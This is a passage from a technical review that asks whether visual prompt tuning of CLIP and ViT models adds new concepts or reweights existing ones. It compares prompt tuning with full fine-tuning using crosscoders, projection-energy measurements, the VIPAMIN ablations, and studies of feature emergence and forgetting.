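None of these papers applies a crosscoder to a vision model before and after prompting. Minder's and Kassem's teams studied language models with retrained weights. Chatzoudis and colleagues studied a vision model, training cross-layer transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/16. These transcoders are related to crosscoders and reconstruct each layer's MLP output from sparse features in that layer and earlier ones. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the original outputs, so sparse dictionaries that span several parts of this model are feasible. But these transcoders connect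 layers of one frozen model and do not compare it with a prompted version.

A suitable experiment would be to train a crosscoder on layer 11 of both CLIP and the same model with prompts. As with PatchSAE, the variant with prompts only in the image encoder would be the harder test. EuroSAT and DTD are the most promising datasets for finding new concepts, and Flowers102 would provide a contrast because its top latents hardly changed.

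Both models divide an image into the same patches, so their activations can be paired one to one if the prompt tokens are left out. The training images should include varied photographs and aerial images as well as the task's own, in case the original model activates a concept on images outside the task. The extra loss term and reserved latents of Delta-Crosscoder would carry over easily, but its training data would not, because Kassem and colleagues partly relied on text generated by the two models, and an image encoder doesn't generate text.

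Each exclusive latent would then have to pass several checks. Latent scaling would remove those that are artefacts of sparsity. A search for shared latents with the same direction, or a few that add up to it, would identify recruited and combined concepts. Measuring the direction's activity in the original CLIP on a large, varied set of images would show whether it was already active on any of them. Suppressing the latent in the prompted model would show whether any of the gain depends on it, and suppressing shared latents of similar strength would show how much damage to expect from any deletion.

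The experiment would also need controls for the crosscoder itself:

- **Shuffled labels.** Prompts trained on randomly reassigned labels add the same number of tokens but cannot learn anything useful about the classes. Exclusive latents that appear with them too are probably side effects of prompting. This is a harder test than two identical models, whose activations do not differ at all.
- **Repeated training.** Given how much dictionaries vary between runs, only latents that return with several random seeds should count.
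- **A planted concept.** Researchers could add an artificial signal to the prompted model's activations, in a direction that CLIP hardly uses, whenever an image shows a river. Varying its strength would reveal how large a new concept must be before the crosscoder gives it a latent.

Without the planted concept, a negative result would be ambiguous, because the crosscoder might be too insensitive to detect a new concept. If it reliably recovered weak planted signals but every other exclusive latent turned out to be an artefact or an old concept, that would be evidence that prompts only reweight what CLIP already has, and much better evidence than the PatchSAE counts. A single latent that passed all the checks on EuroSAT would show that prompts can create a concept, though it might account for only a small share of the accuracy gain.

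## Tasks unlike the pretraining data, and what training the weights adds

Most datasets in Lim and colleagues' comparison consist of ordinary photographs, for which CLIP probably already had suitable concepts. A prompt is more likely to need a new concept when the task differs greatly from the pretraining data. Park and Chung studied such tasks without a concept dictionary, comparing prompts with full fine-tuning and measuring which directions trained prompts add to the activations.

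### Prompts against full fine-tuning

Their main benchmark was VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image-classification tasks, each with 1,000 labelled images for training and validation. Seven "natural" tasks use everyday photographs, and four "specialised" tasks use medical or satellite images. The other eight, called "structured", involve geometry, such as counting the objects in a scene or identifying which way a toy is facing. The models were two ViT-B/16s pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, one using the MoCo-v3 method and the other using MAE.

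Park and Chung ranked the tasks by their similarity to ImageNet. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen model's features and divided its accuracy by that of full fine-tuning. A high ratio means the pretrained features already suit the task. SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, had the highest ratio, and dSprites/loc, a task of locating a simple shape in an image, had the lowest.

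Visual prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 7.6% on the 30% of tasks most similar to the pretraining data, but trailed it by 34.6% on the least similar 30%. These are relative differences, so if full fine-tuning reached 50%, a shortfall of 34.6% would put visual prompt tuning at 32.7%.

Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, because the measures of similarity and success both divide by the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Suppose a linear classifier and prompts both score 40% on two tasks, while full fine-tuning scores 30% on the first and 60% on the second. The first task then has a similarity ratio of 1.33, and prompts lead full fine-tuning by 33%. The second has a ratio of 0.67, and prompts trail by 33%, although their accuracy is the same on both tasks. This may have happened with SUN397, where full fine-tuning reached only 29.1% with about 2.5 images for each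 of the 397 classes.

The accuracies themselves don't have this problem. These are the averages for MoCo-v3, in percent:

| What training changes | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier only | 67.46 | 81.08 | 30.33 |
| Prompts at the first layer (VPT-Shallow) | 67.34 | 82.26 | 37.55 |
| Prompts at every layer (VPT-Deep) | 70.27 | 83.04 | 42.38 |
| All weights | 71.95 | 84.72 | 51.98 |

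On structured tasks, full fine-tuning gained 21.7 points over the linear classifier, while shallow prompts gained 7.2 and deep prompts 12.1. Taken alone, these results suggest that training the weights can supply something these tasks need and that prompts can't provide.

But distance from the pretraining data cannot fully explain the results. On a model pretrained with labels, Jia and colleagues' deep prompts roughly doubled the linear classifier's accuracy on the same group of tasks, to nearly 55%. On natural tasks, shallow prompts on MoCo-v3 did no better than no prompts. Most of those tasks resemble ImageNet, so a lack of concepts probably doesn't explain that result.

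### Which directions trained prompts use

Park and Chung asked whether the values that prompt tokens add in the attention step point in directions that the frozen layer already produces. Without prompts, the layer outputs one vector for each image token, and the span of these vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. If a prompt's value lies within that span, it adds no new direction to the layer's output for that image.

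Projection energy measures how much of the values lies within the span. If uₘ is the value of prompt token m, and P is the projection onto the span, then

projection energy = Σₘ ‖P uₘ‖² / Σₘ ‖uₘ‖²

For example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the frozen outputs vary only in the first two. A prompt value of (3, 0, 4) projects to (3, 0, 0), so its projection energy is 9/25 = 0.36. A value of (3, 4, 0) would have a projection energy of 1.

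Park and Chung tracked this score while training shallow prompts for dSprites/loc, the task least like ImageNet, and it ended near 1. A random direction in D dimensions scores r/D on average for a span of r dimensions. One image gives 197 tokens, so if their outputs are all independent, a random direction should score about 197/768, or 0.26. The trained prompts therefore lay much more within the span than chance would explain, and training had probably moved them there. This somewhat supports the conjecture that gradient descent favors directions to which the later layers already respond.

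However, projection energy is only an indirect measure of new concepts. The span covers one layer's outputs for the task's own images, so the model may already use a direction outside it for other photographs, and a prompt that added this direction would recruit an old concept. Conversely, a value inside the span can still change what a later MLP computes, which could lead to a new concept in a higher layer.

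The result also applies only to the first layer. When Park and Chung repeated the measurement with VPT-Deep, the prompts in later layers did not lie within the spans of those layers' outputs. Deep prompts therefore added directions outside those spans, but they still scored 9.6 points below full fine-tuning on structured tasks.

A second measurement was the entropy of the prompt tokens' attention to the image. If a prompt gives a share aⱼ of this attention to token j, the entropy is −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ, which is highest when every token gets the same share (ln 197 ≈ 5.28 for 197 tokens). Trained prompts came close to this maximum on every task, so they collected information from the whole image almost evenly. Park and Chung see this as a failure to specialise. This uniformity cannot explain the poor results by itself, because it also occurred on the tasks where prompts beat full fine-tuning. On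 a model pretrained with labels, the prompts' attention was more selective.

### Starting prompts outside the span

VIPAMIN, Park and Chung's method, changes only the initial prompt vectors. Ordinary visual prompt tuning sets these vectors randomly, while VIPAMIN builds each one from two parts.

The first part comes from the training images. VIPAMIN averages the tokens of a batch of 256 images position by position, which gives 197 averaged tokens. It then compares a random prompt with these tokens, using the frozen layer's keys, and averages the k tokens that match best. A small k ties the prompt to a small group of tokens.

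The second part points outside the span. VIPAMIN computes the random prompt's value, subtracts everything that lies in the span of the frozen outputs, and works backwards through the value matrix to find a prompt that would produce the remainder. The starting prompt is

(1 − λ) × matched part + λ × outside part

Park and Chung chose k from 2, 8, 32 and 128, and λ from 0, 0.5 and 1, according to accuracy on each task's validation images.

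With MoCo-v3, VIPAMIN's shallow prompts reached 56.68% on structured tasks, 19.1 points above VPT-Shallow and 4.7 above full fine-tuning. With MAE, they reached 57.47%, against 27.50% for VPT-Shallow and 53.82% for full fine-tuning. On dSprites/loc, they also had lower projection energy than randomly initialized prompts. These results could mean that earlier prompts failed because they added no new directions, and that VIPAMIN succeeded by adding some.

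The ablation does not support this. It compares VIPAMIN with its matched part alone, and with Self-Prompt Tuning (SPT), a method that Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024. SPT starts prompts from patch tokens that are typical of the training images. The accuracies are again for MoCo-v3:

| Where shallow prompts start | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (VPT-Shallow) | 67.34 | 82.26 | 37.55 |
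| Typical patch tokens (SPT) | 74.47 | 83.93 | 55.16 |
| Matched part only | 76.50 | 82.85 | 56.51 |
| Matched and outside parts (VIPAMIN) | 76.75 | 84.14 | 56.68 |

The outside part added only 0.17 of the 19.13 points on structured tasks, where new directions should matter most. It added 0.25 points on natural tasks and 1.29 on specialised ones. These gains may come partly from extra tuning, because the full method was tuned over three values of λ, including 0, while the matched part alone had λ fixed at 0.

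The matched prompts also start inside the span. Each output of the attention step is a weighted average of the image tokens' values. If the 197 outputs are independent, they have the same span as the values. A matched prompt is an average of image tokens, so, leaving normalisation aside, its value is an average of theirs and its projection energy for those tokens is 1, the highest possible. Nearly all the improvement on structured tasks therefore came with prompts that started at this maximum. Training may have moved them afterwards, but the improvement did not require them to start outside the span.

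The results for dSprites/loc are consistent with this. Prompts initialized from randomly chosen patch tokens reached 75.7%, and VIPAMIN reached 75.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.84 over three runs. Full fine-tuning reached 63.8%.

### New concepts or better training

VIPAMIN's gains on photographs also suggest that it mainly makes prompts easier to train. Park and Chung tested shallow prompts on MoCo-v3 with five datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars, using eight training images per class. Average accuracy was 41.7% when the prompts started from random values, 65.5% when they started from random patch tokens, and 66.4% with VIPAMIN. The model probably already had the basic concepts, since ImageNet contains many photographs of birds and dogs, yet changing the starting values raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

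A test with larger MAE models had a similar result. On flowers, training from random starts failed with the very large ViT-H/14, while training with VIPAMIN remained stable. A larger model probably has at least as many useful concepts as a smaller one, so a missing concept is an unlikely cause of the failure. Xiao and colleagues also describe earlier work on models pretrained without labels, in which better starting values and regularisation narrowed the gap between prompting and full fine-tuning.

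Two results support the opposite view. With MAE, the tasks least like ImageNet tended to do best with a large λ and a small k, as one would expect if they needed directions from outside the span. However, Park and Chung rescaled each task's accuracies to run from 0 to 1 before comparing the settings, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can look as large as one of ten points.

The other result comes from a dataset of retina photographs used to grade eye disease, where adding the outside part brought the final class-token vectors of prompted models closer to those of a fully fine-tuned model. The difference was consistent across images (p < 2 × 10⁻⁷) but small. One measure of the distance between the spans of the two sets of vectors fell from 14.56 to 14.03, or by less than 4%.

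Park and Chung treat the fine-tuned model as the ideal in this comparison, although it was slightly less accurate than VIPAMIN (74.2% against 74.39%). Moving towards the fine-tuned model would be evidence of a new concept only if fine-tuning had created one, and nobody tested whether it had.

The original shortfall of 34.6% is therefore weak evidence about what a frozen model can do. With better starting values, the same kind of prompt outperformed full fine-tuning on structured tasks. A developer whose prompts fail on an unusual task should try other starting values before concluding that the model lacks the right concepts.

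This doesn't prove that the old concepts were enough, because well-trained prompts might have led the later layers to form new ones, whether or not they started inside the span. The coin experiments on untrained transformers showed that successful prompting doesn't prove the model was already using the information.

Full fine-tuning kept an advantage on some tasks. With MoCo-v3, it beat both the shallow and deep versions of VIPAMIN on three of the 19:

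| Task | Full fine-tuning | Better version of VIPAMIN |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.8% | 86.83% |
| Orientation of a simple shape | 49.0% | 47.81% |
| Horizontal viewing angle of a toy | 31.5% | 29.27% |

Two of these tasks depend on which way something is facing. The model may lack a good concept for that, but the gaps are small and prompts scored higher on other geometric tasks. On EuroSAT, where MaPLe recruited the most latents in CLIP, the two approaches scored within 0.3 points of each other.

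Model size made a larger difference. On ViT-Tiny, pretrained with MAE, full fine-tuning beat shallow VIPAMIN on 16 of 19 tasks, including flowers (55.78% to 46.60%) and house numbers (84.29% to 69.30%). Two explanations fit these accuracies. A small model may have fewer concepts for prompts to reuse. Or, as Park and Chung suspect, its attention heads, which have only 16 dimensions each, may leave too little room for prompts to act without disturbing the image tokens.

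### What prompt tokens come to resemble

Park and Chung report that Wang, Cheng and colleagues saw ordinary prompt tokens drift towards the distribution of patch tokens during training. This observation led to SPT, which starts the prompt tokens in that distribution so that they have less far to move.

This drift would also help explain the high projection energy. The values of an image's patch tokens lie in the span of the layer's outputs, so prompts that come to resemble patch tokens should move into that span too, and the two findings may reflect the same change.

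If so, a trained prompt acts somewhat like an extra patch added to every image. The frozen layers were trained on many similar tokens, which makes it more plausible that prompts work through existing concepts. But a prompt can have typical statistics without matching any real patch, and a small component in an unusual direction could still matter.

Each prompt also may not stand for a recognisable part of an image. Park and Chung illustrate their matching step with a photograph of a bakery, in which two random prompts selected different groups of tokens, covering areas such as the display racks and the shelves of bread. But VIPAMIN matches prompts to tokens averaged over 256 images, which probably removes most of the content and leaves mainly the position. That position information may be useful for a task like dSprites/loc, where the answer is a position.

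Wang and colleagues, whose interpretable prompts appeared at the start of this account, build the connection to image regions into the method. They train a set of vectors called prototypes for each of several layers. If e is the vector of a patch and qₖ is prototype k, the match between them is

aₖ = exp(−‖e − qₖ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−‖e − qₗ‖²)

plus a trained term for the patch's position. Each patch joins the region of the prototype that matches it best. The prompt for that prototype is then the weighted average of the patch vectors in its region. In a photograph of a bird, for example, one prototype might collect the patches of the wing, and its prompt would be an average of those patches.

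Shallow layers have more prototypes than deeper layers, to capture fine details. A trained grouping step merges related prompts from the shallow layers, so that several small details can form one larger part. An additional loss penalizes differences between the merged regions and those of the last layer.

A prompt of this kind is an average of patch vectors, so it cannot contain a direction that is absent from them. Wang and colleagues still report higher accuracy than with ordinary visual prompts on benchmarks of closely related classes. Useful prompts for such photographs therefore need not introduce new directions at their own layer. But the design imposes this limit, so the result does not show what prompts become when training can set them to any vector.

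### A proof that weight training can add a feature

A prompt can change the inputs to a frozen neuron but not its weights, whereas training the weights can make the neuron respond to a new pattern. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that fine-tuning can do this without disturbing the features learned in pretraining.

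Their network is far simpler than a ViT. It receives a vector x of d random numbers and has to predict

y = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

where the sum runs over m + 1 directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Each direction is a feature. The network has m + 1 hidden neurons, and pretraining has already aligned m of them with the first m directions. The last neuron is almost zero and points in a random direction. "New" therefore has an exact meaning here, since the last feature played no part in the pretraining task and no neuron represents it.

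A small case shows why remapping isn't enough. Suppose a task uses one old feature and one new one, and the network can change only the old feature's output weight. The missing term is positive on average, so the best choice is to raise this weight from 1 to about 1.32, which reduces the mean squared error only from 0.50 to 0.45. Aligning a second neuron with the missing direction removes the error completely.

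Boursier and Flammarion assume "two-timescale" training, in which the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden neurons. In the idealised limit, the output weights are always the best ones for the current neurons. Each hidden neuron then keeps its length and only changes direction, at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its length. With the same gradient, a neuron of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. The neuron with near-zero length can therefore turn to the new direction before the pretrained ones have moved noticeably.

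With unlimited data and large enough m and d, the new neuron almost certainly converges to the missing direction. After a time proportional to m, its misalignment shrinks exponentially. The old features' output weights first compensate for the missing feature, as in the small case, then return to 1 as the new neuron comes to represent it.

For limited data, the paper also proves that the number of examples required is proportional to d and doesn't depend on how many features pretraining supplied. The same number is not enough for a network that starts from random weights. Pretraining thus helps the network learn a feature that was absent from pretraining.

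The proof shows that training the weights can create a feature, but not that fine-tuning a large vision model usually does. It assumes that the old features were learned perfectly and that there is a spare neuron with almost no weight. It also does not address whether a prompt could do the same, because the network has no attention layer through which a prompt could act. Boursier and Flammarion note that LoRA could solve their task, so the task does not require training every weight.

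### Features that appear while a vision transformer trains

Researchers studying real vision transformers have to find the features before they can tell which ones are new. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed a ViT-Tiny through 300 epochs of training from scratch on ImageNet. They trained SAEs, each with 960 latents, on the class token at different epochs and layers, and recorded how strongly every latent fired on 50,000 test images.

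They used two methods to check whether a latent found at one checkpoint is also present at another. The first applies the same SAE to the other checkpoint and tests whether the latent ranks the images in a similar order. The second searches the other checkpoint's own SAE for the latent with the most similar ranking. They kept the higher of the two scores, because a fixed SAE can miss a feature that has rotated and a new SAE can fail to rediscover one that is still there.

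A feature counts as present wherever its score is more than half of its best score at any other checkpoint or layer. It emerges at the first of several consecutive epochs in which it is present in some layer. Because the standard is relative, a feature with a score of 0.3 counts as absent if its best score elsewhere is 0.8, but present if its best score elsewhere is 0.5. A feature that "emerges" may therefore have existed earlier in a weaker form. By contrast, the missing feature in Boursier and Flammarion's proof is absent by construction.

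Later checkpoints had more latents that responded mainly to one class, meaning that the top class activated them more than twice as strongly as the next. The following counts cover the active latents that Järve and colleagues classified:

| Epoch | Active latents | Specific to one class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

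Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. Training the weights evidently builds many features for particular classes, though some of them may combine simpler features that the model already had.

Features also moved between layers, mostly early in training. In the regions with the most movement, they shifted an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. At most 4% of features from any checkpoint and layer moved deeper. Features in deeper layers settled earlier and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

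If a feature first became detectable in layer 11 and later also appeared in layer 8, someone who examined only layer 8 would mistake it for a new one. Researchers could make the same error when comparing a single layer before and after adaptation, whether they trained prompts or weights.

Järve and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, where the model starts with useful features learned from thousands of images and usually changes much less. They suggest studying it next, and repeating their work with different random seeds and with patch tokens.

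### Features that fade

Training the weights can also damage features needed for an earlier task. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, studied this in networks that learn one task after another. They describe each feature by a vector φᵢ. Its direction identifies the feature, and its length shows how strongly the layer encodes it. Training can rotate this vector or change its length.

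A feature is easier to read when it overlaps little with the others. Masip and colleagues measure this by its capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74. If the first then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) ≈ 0.41. Forgetting can also occur without a change in capacity, because later layers may still read the old direction after the feature has rotated. Retraining those layers would fix this, but it could not recover information lost through fading.

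In a simplified linear model, features that are inactive during the new task receive no gradient and don't change, unless the optimiser also shrinks unused weights. The features most at risk are those that are active but count towards different answers in the new task.

Masip and colleagues then trained a ViT on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, split into five successive tasks of two classes each. They used a crosscoder to give each feature a separate direction at every stage, and tracked the five most important features of each task. They measured importance by combining how well a feature predicted the task's labels with how much the classifier relied on it.

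The features' lengths grew while the model trained on their task and shrank when it moved on to others, but their overlap stayed largely stable. To test whether accuracy had fallen only because the classifier still used the features' old directions, the team built a new classifier from the current ones. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others, which suggests that the shrinking caused most of the loss. In two earlier layers, features gained capacity instead.

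By this method, a crosscoder latent would count as a new feature if its vector had almost no length before a task and a substantial length afterwards. Growth alone does not show that a feature is new, because it may have started with a moderate length. Much of what weight training did here could therefore also be reweighting, with some features growing stronger and others weaker.

Masip and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The results come from one small benchmark with four random seeds, and a different crosscoder might divide the features differently. Overlap mattered more when the model had to choose among all the classes seen so far, instead of only the two in each task.

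A prompt can also weaken features, by taking attention from the image tokens or shifting their activations, but removing the prompt restores every feature of the original model. A feature that faded during weight training stays lost unless the developer kept a copy of the old weights.
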